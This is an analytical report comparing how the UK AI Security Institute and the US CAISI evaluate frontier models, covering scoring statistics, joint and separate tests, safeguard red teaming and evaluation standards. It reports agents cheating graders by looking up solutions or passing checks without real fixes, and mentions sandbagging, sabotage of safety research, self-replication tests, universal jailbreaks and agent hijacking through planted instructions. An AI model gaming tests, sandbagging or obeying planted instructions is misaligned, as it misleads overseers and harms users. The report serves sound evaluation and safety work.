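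AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* calls the second measure by its usual name, pass@k, which is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. AISI staff describe pass rates as the main statistic they report from pre-deployment tests. Readers need to know k to interpret a pass rate. AISI gave the number of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview, reporting that the model completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

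The right measure depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before the defenders respond. The 20% success rate matters for an attacker with only one chance, while the 89% chance of at least one success matters for one who can try ten times unnoticed. The 89% assumes that attempts are independent, but often they are not, since a model that lacks a necessary skill may fail all ten times for the same reason.

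### Scoring, and catching models that cheat

Scores also depend heavily on whether a test gives partial credit. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69%) in The Last Ones, but finished the whole attack only 30% of the time. CAISI gives partial credit on ExploitBench, where a model can collect up to 16 markers per flaw for increasingly powerful attacks, but counts only complete solutions on CTF-Archive. AISI uses language models to grade open-ended answers. These models follow marking guides written by specialists, and AISI calibrates them against human scores.

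An automatic grader can also accept work that it should reject. In late 2025 CAISI used a language model to search its old test logs, and found agents that had looked up solutions or passed the grader without doing the intended task. Successful cheating seemed relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent that cheated most often did so on 5 of 498 tasks, by writing code that passed the checks without a general fix. This would raise its score by about one percentage point. The effect can be much larger on a small benchmark. CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, had loopholes in several of its 15 tasks.

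By July 2026 AISI had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has released two open-source tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, that help evaluators examine transcripts of what an agent did. The institutes have converged here, since both now check the final score against the transcript.

### Comparing with a person or with another model

AISI often compares models with human experts, because a score of 40% means little on its own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives every narrow cyber task a length, the time an expert would need to complete it. Staff timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. They then calculated each model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, this was 16 minutes.

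CAISI compares models with each other, using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI estimated the eight-month lag by plotting the scores against release dates.

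This method can combine many benchmarks even when some models have not been tested on all of them. But it gives each model a single ability score, and models have uneven strengths. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 200 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro overall but slightly below it on all three mathematics contests. A lag in months is also relative to American models that keep improving. If those models become dangerous, a Chinese model eight months behind them may be dangerous as well.

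AISI's comparison with human experts is easier to connect to harm, because a model that can replace 20 hours of skilled work helps an attacker regardless of which country is ahead. But experts work at different speeds, and some tasks that are quick for people are hard for models.

### Stating the uncertainty

Suppose a model solves 14 of 40 tasks, or 35%. If the tasks are a random sample of the problems that testers care about, the standard error is

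√(0.35 × 0.65 / 40) = 0.075.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, or roughly 15 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%. A second model that scores 45% on the same number of tasks is not clearly better. The testers would need about 350 tasks to reduce the margin to 5 points.

Results from long simulations depend much more on chance, because each attempt is expensive and so few are run. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, but that improvement could be luck. Cooling Tower gave AISI stronger evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before and the new version did so in three of ten attempts.

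Both institutes publish error estimates. AISI estimates the error in its time horizons by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs to see how much the result changes. It also warns that the longest estimates are based on only six tasks of eight hours or more. In July it put the horizon of the best models at about 14 hours with a budget of 50 million tokens. The longest task in the suite in May took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is best read as "very long" rather than as a measurement.

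CAISI reported GLM-5.2's score on CTF-Archive as 39.3 ± 2.9%. The 2.9 matches one standard error for 112 successes on 285 challenges, so a 95% interval would be almost twice as wide. For the combined scores in CAISI's DeepSeek assessment, the ± figure already gives a 95% interval. Readers who assume the same of the GLM-5.2 score will think it more precise than it is. Neither range accounts for the possibility that testers used a poor prompt or too small a budget.

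### Why Inspect does not make scores comparable

Two teams can use the same version of Inspect and still choose different tasks, prompts, tools, token budgets and scoring rules. These choices can change the results substantially. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. If AISI had published the first figure and CAISI the second, they would have seemed to disagree seriously about the models, even though they had only chosen different budgets.

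CAISI similarly warns that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, which it attributes to probable differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. The model itself can also change, as Mythos Preview did between AISI's two tests.

To rerun each other's tests, the institutes would need a record of the prompts, tools, budgets, exact model and task versions, token-counting method, number of attempts and scoring rule. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 contains much of this. But PortBench is private, so AISI could rerun that test only if CAISI shared the tasks. Using Inspect does not by itself settle these details, but the institutes can agree on them when they work together, as they did for the Chinese model Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

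### Chemistry, biology and autonomy

The AI Security Institute (AISI) begins its chemistry and biology tests with sets of questions. In an early study, it gave models 101 questions on microbiology, and accuracy rose from about 5% for models from 2021 to 60% for those from 2023. A model that answers correctly may still be unable to help someone in a laboratory, so AISI also uses longer tasks or randomised trials. In a human uplift study, some people attempt a harmless task with the help of an AI model and others with existing tools such as internet search. The difference between the groups is a much more direct measure of risk, but the studies are slow and AISI cannot run one for every model. In October 2026, AISI also published tests of whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will offer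 less protection.

CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models include no comparable test of practical help with weapons. They do include general science questions, and the GLM-5.2 assessment also tests whether the model answers sensitive biological queries. CAISI scores those answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counts against the model as much as a correct one. CAISI's mandate still covers biological and chemical risks, so it may well run capability tests in these areas without publishing them.

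The difference is larger for autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction. AISI's RepliBench benchmark tests the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. AISI also tests whether models can do AI research and whether they would sabotage research on AI safety. It has studied how to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Sandbagging could undermine every other result, because testers would conclude that a model lacks an ability it actually has.

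In AISI's autonomy tests, the best models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time by the end of 2025, up from under 5% in late 2023. CAISI measures similar skills with PortBench and SWE-bench Verified, but reports them as software engineering and does not connect them to a scenario in which people lose control of a system.

### Testing safeguards

AISI relies mainly on red teaming. It measures safeguards partly by how long its specialists take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting around them. Protections had improved by December 2025 but varied between companies, and those on every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

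For its main test of cyber safeguards, CAISI uses a fixed set of 30 malicious requests. It records how often a model complies, then repeats the test with whichever of 30 publicly known jailbreaks works best on that model. It also checks how much relevant detail the answers contain, because a model may appear to comply without providing anything useful. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests. It never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks but have no openly malicious purpose, so a test of only obvious misuse would have missed this behavior.

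The institutes' safeguard scores measure different things. In 2025, when CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This is a large difference in resistance to a known attack. But a model that does well on this test might still fail after a few hours against one of AISI's specialists, who can invent an attack the developer has not seen. For open-weight models, any such test sets only a lower limit on misuse, because someone who runs the model can remove its safeguards.

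CAISI gives special attention to agent hijacking, which it defines as planting malicious instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a website. The victim is the agent's user. In CAISI's private benchmark, an agent works with invented emails, calendars and documents while CAISI tries to divert it. Testers use one set of examples to find the most effective known attack and another to measure its success. AISI splits its tasks in the same way during elicitation to avoid inflated results. CAISI also uses an automated system that develops new attacks for each model, which makes this part of its work more like AISI's red teaming.

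### Risks that only one institute tests

*Science* published AISI's large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people in December 2025. The institute has also examined whether chatbots misinform voters, whether models flatter their users and whether they admit to being AI when asked. CAISI has published no comparable programme on these subjects, or on the crimes that AISI's criminal misuse team studies.

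In 2024, before the British government ruled out bias as a focus for AISI, the institute asked a model to recommend careers to invented teenagers who had identical interests but whose parents differed in wealth. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent.

CAISI's evaluations include a political test that has no British equivalent. CAISI asks a model questions on subjects where the Chinese Communist Party has a known position, and calculates the share of the party's talking points that the answers support. If there are ten relevant talking points and an answer supports two, it scores 20%. CAISI put these questions to Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in four languages. Its answers supported about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but only 7%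 in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the effect. CAISI had expanded the question set since its first DeepSeek report, and warned that the scores were not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

CAISI measures agreement with one party's claims, so its score cannot show whether a model is politically neutral. An American model could get an excellent score and still repeat another government's propaganda.

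## Joint tests, and separate tests of the same models

AISI and its American counterpart have tested several of the same models, sometimes together and sometimes separately. These tests are the most direct evidence of whether either institute could rely on the other's results, because only the testing changes while the model stays roughly the same.

### The April 2024 memorandum

Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, Donelan described it as a way for the institutes to follow through on the Bletchley commitments. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), which summarises the memorandum, the institutes intended to:

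- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes;
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
- collaborate on technical research;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information about all their activities, within the limits of national law and contracts.

The two governments also planned to work with others on international standards for testing. They wanted "increasing alignment over time", so convergence was an official goal of the partnership.

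The publicity promised somewhat more than the memorandum did. The UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024) announced "expert personnel exchanges", though the institutes had only agreed to explore them. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* added that the institutes would share access to models, but the published summary mentions only sharing information. The reference to contracts matters because a developer can use its contract with one institute to restrict what the other sees.

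The institutes kept the most specific promise within eight months by testing Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 with Singapore's institute. They also made some progress on infrastructure. By December 2024, US AISI was running cyber tests with agents built on Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, according to their joint report on OpenAI's o1 model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The evidence is weakest for staff exchanges. Posts listed on UK AISI's website up to late October 2026 include partnerships with institutes in Canada and Australia but no staff exchange with the US, though some staff may have moved between the institutes without an announcement.

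In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a broad memorandum on science and technology that again called for staff exchanges. It also called for AISI and CAISI to work towards best practice in measuring AI models and to improve their understanding of the most advanced ones. American officials suspended the deal in December 2025 because of disagreements over trade. The institutes still published a joint assessment of a Chinese model seven months later, so their cooperation does not seem to have depended on the deal.

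### Claude 3.5 Sonnet: two sets of tests in one report

In autumn 2024 Anthropic gave US AISI and UK AISI early access to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it released on 22 October. The institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* both called the work joint testing. MLex, a regulatory news service, was more sceptical. Its *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and described the tests as parallel.

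MLex's description was more accurate. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain in their technical report that they ran tests independently but worked together to improve the methods and interpret the findings.

The two institutes shared much of their set-up. Their agents worked in the same kind of loop and used the same tools, including a command line, a Python interpreter and Ghidra, a program for reverse-engineering compiled software. Staff at both institutes began with a trial set of tasks, read the results by hand, and fixed any prompts or environments that had held the model back. Both institutes reported uncertainty as one standard error.

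The two institutes used different tasks. To test cyber ability, the UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately with outside help. The US AISI used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. Both counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts.

AISI found the upgraded Sonnet better than the other models in its comparison. The model solved 90% of the easiest tasks, against 82% for the previous Sonnet. The US AISI found it slightly worse than the best comparison model, at 32.5% against 35%. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because neither test set was large enough to rank two similar models reliably. AISI's gap was about two tasks out of 29. The US AISI's gap was one task out of 40, and its next report gave the same Sonnet a score of 35%.

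AISI did not publish its biology results, so outsiders cannot compare them with the US AISI's. The US AISI used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. With software for analysing genetic sequences, the model did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and proteins. It matched them at reading tables, but was much weaker at interpreting figures, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and planning molecular cloning. AISI may have had good security reasons for withholding its results, but nobody outside the institutes and Anthropic can tell whether the two teams reached the same view of the model's biological risks.

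AISI also tested how much a human could help the model. When the agent failed at a cyber task, a tester might describe the weakness it had missed, or correct it and let it continue. This gives some idea of how much expertise a human attacker would need. The American cyber tests had no equivalent, though in the next joint report the US AISI suggested doing more of this kind of testing in future.

The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or ready for release. They had access to it for only a limited time. They had also tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Sonnet, which helped them avoid underestimating the new model but made it harder to compare Sonnet fairly with OpenAI's models.

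### OpenAI's o1: a conflict that the tasks may explain

The institutes used the same arrangement for o1, but this time they did not test safeguards. They published the results in December 2024. A summary on NIST's website calls the tests "separate but complementary". OpenAI mentioned the tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results.

The institutes received an early version of o1 that lacked some of the protections planned for public release. It had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so both institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. A version that handled tools better might have scored higher.

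Sonnet appears in both joint reports, so it provides a useful reference point for o1's cyber scores:

| Model | AISI, technical non-expert tasks | AISI, apprentice tasks | US AISI, Cybench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November report | 90% | 36% | 32.5% |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, December report | 90% | 46% | 35% |
| o1, December report | 79% | 46% or 36% | 45% |

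o1 ranked differently in the institutes' tests. On Cybench, it solved 18 of the 40 tasks and Sonnet solved 14. It solved every task that any other model solved, plus three that none did. In AISI's tests, o1 did no better than Sonnet overall and was often slightly worse, though within the margin of error.

Chance could explain some of this. o1 solved every Cybench task that Sonnet solved and only four others. If the models were equally good, all four tasks on which they differed would favour o1 one time in 16 (0.5^4 = 0.0625). The result suggests, though not strongly, that o1 was better at these tasks.

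The choice of tasks probably matters more. All three tasks that only o1 solved involved cryptography. AISI's suite also covered network operations and work inside operating systems, so a model that was especially good at cryptography could do better on Cybench but not on AISI's tests. Cybench is public, so AISI could have checked this by running it, but the report describes no such test. The conflict is therefore weak evidence that the institutes' methods had diverged, but neither institute reproduced the other's result.

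The British figures would also be hard to reproduce because the report gives o1 two different scores on apprentice-level tasks, 46% in the summary and 36% of 13 tasks in the detailed results. The summary figure is more likely to be correct, since six successes out of 13 is 46% and no whole number of successes out of 13 gives 36%. Sonnet's score at this level rose from 36% of 14 tasks in November to 46% in December, so AISI had probably changed the task list or the difficulty ratings.

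Cyber experts from the NSA and CISA helped the US AISI by reading transcripts of the tests and giving opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were. So the NSA was helping to interpret pre-release tests 18 months before Trump's June 2026 order gave it a formal role.

AISI's list of posts includes no third joint pre-deployment evaluation. AISI published its 2026 tests of new American models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, under its own name. The institutes may have kept working together on unreleased models in private, but their published joint testing of such models stopped just before Trump returned to office.

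### The same benchmarks on Llama 3.1

The institutes had also tried running the same tests on the same model, in October and November 2024. This was a pilot exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the group of national institutes that first met in San Francisco that November. The British, American and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which they could use without negotiating access. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* says that they wanted to learn about testing methods rather than about the model, and so accepted benchmarks that were probably too easy for it.

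| Benchmark | UK | US | Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems (% correct) | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 |
| SQuAD2.0, reading comprehension (F1 score) | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 77.5 |

For GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their results differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much it could write. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after the correction. The final British and American scores were only 1.6 points apart.

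This is the clearest published case of the two institutes getting nearly the same result from the same test. All three institutes needed shared code, shared logs and weekly meetings to agree on results for a school mathematics test, and a cyber test has many more settings to match.

The SQuAD2.0 results stayed far apart, with the US AISI's score 9.4 points higher than the UK AISI's. This benchmark includes questions that the given passage does not answer, to test whether the model makes something up. Its F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), combines precision P (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall R (how much of the correct answer it includes). The US AISI gave the model detailed instructions, asked it to reason before answering, and spent extra time improving the prompt. The UK AISI gave only basic instructions and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

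The institutes deliberately varied their prompts to see how much the score would change, so neither score was a mistake. But each published margin of error was less than half a point and did not account for the choice of prompt, though another reasonable prompt could change the score by nine points. Similarly, the institutes warned that the error bars in their o1 tests did not reflect how the results might change with a different agent.

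Only the US AISI ran the exercise's third benchmark, which covered 14 languages, so there was no British result to compare. The Network discussed ways to avoid surprises, including having institutes register their methods beforehand. It later ran a joint exercise on agents, which AISI described in July 2025. That exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. These are much closer to the institutes' main concerns than school mathematics is.

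### Finding holes in safeguards

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described how AISI and CAISI had looked for weaknesses in the companies' systems and helped fix them. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits both companies with providing in-depth access, including to internal tools and unpublished details of their safeguards.

Two institutes can more easily agree that a safeguard has a weakness than agree on a capability score. If one institute finds a way around a filter, the other can try the same attack without the two first agreeing on a set of tasks or a token budget.

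AISI called the collaboration with CAISI successful, but did not say which institute found which weaknesses or whether their staff attacked the systems together. The work does show that both had unusually deep access to the same companies a few months after the American institute changed its name and mandate.

### Kimi K3: one assessment under two names

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of the model's cyber abilities. Unlike the two reports from 2024, the assessment did not separate the British and American results.

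The assessment relied on two tests. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on known software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 also failed to do this, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

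The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable models did so in six or seven.

The published assessment does not specify which institute ran which test. AISI built The Last Ones, and CAISI had already adapted ExploitBench for its own assessment of GLM-5.2. The charts credit CAISI, and The Decoder also attributes the trend analysis to CAISI. Most likely, each institute ran the test it knew best and the two agreed on the conclusions. There is no sign that both ran the same test to compare scores.

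If they divided the work that way, they cooperated more closely than in 2024, because each institute endorsed conclusions that depended partly on the other's results. Such reliance is part of what makes two testing systems compatible.

Readers would still need more detail about the set-up to reproduce the scores. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9, in an assessment it completed on 8 July. The joint figure, published 15 days later, was 24%. If the two scores came from separate runs with similar errors, the gap is about twice the standard error of the difference. It could be due to chance or to a change of settings, and the published text contains no explanation.

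The comparison has other limits. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests on it. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, but used more tasks for other models. They also switched off some protections on the American models, so the results compare what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

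TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Moonshot later published the model's weights. AISI had planned to give Kimi K3 the same tests as other open-weight models once the weights were published, but its list of posts showed no such results by late October.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

The institutes had already tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 separately, each choosing its own tasks, settings and comparison models. Their conclusions seem to differ. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the two models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, while CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind.

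| | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5; 5 months behind | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6; 4 months behind |
| AISI, The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5; more than 7 months behind | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5; almost 7 months behind |
| CAISI, cyber | No lag stated | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6; about 4 months behind |
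| CAISI, overall ability | Similar to GPT-5; about 8 months behind | Similar to GPT-5.2; about 6 months behind |

AISI and CAISI both found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The institutes used different challenges and counted tokens differently. AISI used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also found that GLM-5.2 matched the leading models from when Opus 4.6 was released at all four difficulty levels.

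This is the best public evidence that the two institutes can reach the same conclusion about a dangerous ability using different tests. The match is approximate, though. On CAISI's set of hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors. The institutes may also have discussed their findings before publication, since CAISI (2026) published its assessment in the same month as AISI.

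AISI and CAISI seem to disagree about DeepSeek mostly because their figures cover different abilities. AISI's figure covers only cyber ability, which counted for just a fifth of CAISI's overall result. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall lag also reflects a test of abstract reasoning, where it was 17 percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6, and a test of rewriting programs in other languages, where it was 16 points behind.

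CAISI also had little evidence about DeepSeek's cyber capabilities. DeepSeek's cyber score came from one benchmark, and CAISI estimated it from a subset of the benchmark's 285 tasks. The score is therefore a poor check on AISI's five-month figure.

AISI's own results for DeepSeek depend on how long the task is. On The Last Ones, a long simulated attack, DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best model at cyber tasks even then. By this measure, DeepSeek is more than seven months behind the best models, so AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months slightly understates the lag. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. The number of completed steps also does not show whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not keep to a long plan.

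The institutes measure lag differently, which could account for another month or two. AISI finds a closed model with a similar score and takes the difference between the release dates. CAISI makes such comparisons too, but it also fits a straight line through the scores of leading American models over time. It then measures the lag from the date when the line reaches a model's score to the date of that model's release.

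Suppose American companies release a model scoring 800 in January and another scoring 1,000 in May, and a Chinese company releases one scoring 900 in September. The line through the two American scores reaches 900 in March, which gives a lag of six months. Matching the Chinese model to a single American model instead gives a lag of eight or four months, depending on which the tester considers more similar.

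The institutes also compare different groups of models: AISI compares open-weight with closed models, while CAISI compares Chinese with American ones. This makes little difference for DeepSeek and GLM, which are both Chinese and open-weight. But AISI would group an American open-weight model with them, while CAISI would group it with closed American models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to estimate the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

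Other estimates for DeepSeek vary about as much. The company put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The paper found that figure broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead over China. The difference between five and eight months is therefore no reason to think either institute got its test wrong.

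AISI's finding that the gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed may matter more to defenders than the gap's exact length. A shorter gap leaves them less time to prepare before attackers can download a model with similar abilities. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But the newer estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones released by February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought large jumps in cyber ability. Nobody yet knows whether open-weight developers will match those jumps as quickly.

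### Cost and the leading American models

The institutes' estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's relative cost depended heavily on the reference model. AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much, on tasks that both models solved every time. CAISI found a much smaller difference when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

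Both results can be right. AISI chose a comparison model with similar cyber ability, while CAISI first excluded American models that cost much more per token than DeepSeek or performed much worse. CAISI's comparison is probably more useful to someone choosing the cheapest suitable model. AISI's is better for estimating how much less an attacker might pay for abilities that only a closed model offered a few months earlier.

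Both institutes also tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and found them among the strongest models for cyber tasks, but their results do not settle which is better at cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored higher on the hacking challenges (70.5% to 65.6%), though the gap is small enough to be chance, and Mythos Preview was well ahead on ExploitBench (57.2% to 40.7%).

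### Shared tasks, shared settings and results

Apart from the Llama exercise, the institutes do not appear to have published two sets of scores from the same test for comparison. Where they agree, it is mostly because different tests led to similar conclusions.

| Exercise | Shared tasks | Shared settings | Agreement of results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | No | Basic agent design, tools and error reporting | Cyber rankings differed by one or two tasks; no public British biology results |
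| Llama 3.1, October–November 2024 | GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 | Partly; prompts differed | UK and US 1.6 points apart on GSM8K and 9.4 apart on SQuAD2.0 |
| OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | No | Basic agent design, tools and error reporting | Different cyber rankings, probably because of the tasks |
| Safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Both examined the same companies' safeguards | Not public | Not public |
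| Kimi K3, July 2026 | One combined assessment; no sign that both ran the same test | One published set-up | Joint conclusions, with no separate scores to compare |
| GLM-5.2, tested separately in 2026 | No | Different budgets | Both found its cyber ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested separately in 2026 | No | Different budgets | 5 to more than 7 months behind on cyber (AISI); about 8 months behind overall (CAISI) |
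| Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, tested separately in 2026 | No | Different budgets | Both among the strongest models; order depends on the test |

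## Guidance and standards for evaluation

The British, American and Singaporean institutes needed shared code and weekly meetings to agree on a score for a school mathematics test. Written guidance should reduce that need. If two institutes follow the same rules for prompts, error estimates and records, each can use the other's results without spending weeks finding out how they were produced.

Both countries have published a good deal of guidance. AISI mostly publishes research papers, blog posts and software, while NIST publishes numbered documents, usually as drafts for public comment.

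### How a testing habit becomes a standard

A standard often starts as a practice that testers already follow, which an institute then writes down so that others can copy it. Staff at UK AISI and CAISI both began reading transcripts of what AI agents did, because cheating may not show in a final score. UK AISI published a case study of transcript analysis in October 2025 and a step-by-step procedure early in 2026.

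Several institutes may then agree on a text. AISI and CAISI wrote a joint paper on analysing logs, and in July 2026 the International Network recommended log analysis to evaluators generally. The Network, whose current name is abbreviated to NAAIMES, set out its guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

The last stage is a formal standard from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose national members negotiate and vote on the text. Formal standards are voluntary too, but a law or contract can refer to one, and a company then has to follow it to comply or win the contract. Less formal principles can also gain force this way. The Network's document notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and their results to apply outside the test.

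The two countries' work fits on this path as follows:

| Stage | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institute practice | CAISI's benchmark comparisons and transcript checks | AISI's attack simulations, red teaming and transcript checks |
| Published guidance | AI 800-1 and AI 800-2 (drafts), AI 800-3 (report) | AISI's papers and tools for safeguards, statistics, elicitation and transcripts |
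| Agreement among institutes | The Network's July 2026 document | The same document |
| Formal standards | A NIST outline for a standard on AI testing | BSI, the national standards body, represents Britain at ISO |

### AI 800-1: managing misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the first document in its AI 800 series, was aimed at companies that develop frontier models. The US AISI released a first draft in July 2024, as part of its work under Biden's order, and a second in January 2025. The document sets seven objectives for developers: identify how people might misuse a model, plan for this, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose how they did all of this.

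Work on the first objective begins before training. A developer looks at similar models already in use to predict what the new one will be able to do, then writes "threat profiles". Each profile covers who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would need to complete, which of those tasks the model would help with, and the harm that could follow. The developer then estimates how much risk the model adds beyond that of existing tools.

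The advice on measurement is close to AISI's own approach. Developers should start with cheap tests and move on to slower, more precise ones if the results are worrying or unclear. They should get the best performance they can out of the model, including by fine-tuning it. If a real attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, developers should allow for that when they interpret the score.

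Under NIST's guidance, red teams may attempt a harmless substitute for the real crime, provided that the substitute is no harder. If a well-resourced team fails at the substitute, a criminal with similar resources will probably fail at the crime. NIST also wanted the team to know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and to have no incentive to fail.

The draft covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out accidental harm, so a developer could follow the whole document without testing whether its model might act against its operators' wishes. Yet the draft's definition of a dangerous model, borrowed from Biden's executive order, includes models that could evade human control.

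### What changed with the administration

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that NIST opened the consultation on the second draft on 15 January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order five days later. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the consultation was due to run until 15 March, and the draft also relied on an act of Congress and a national security memorandum, so the revocation did not remove its entire legal basis.

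NIST does not seem to have finalized its draft guide on misuse risks. An update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the draft as still active in August 2025. But more than a year and a half has now passed since the consultation, so finishing the guide does not look like a priority.

CAISI's next major guidance, AI 800-2, was for technical staff who evaluate AI systems at organisations that develop, use or independently test them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026. The draft has three parts: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI based it partly on its experience of testing frontier models with American companies.

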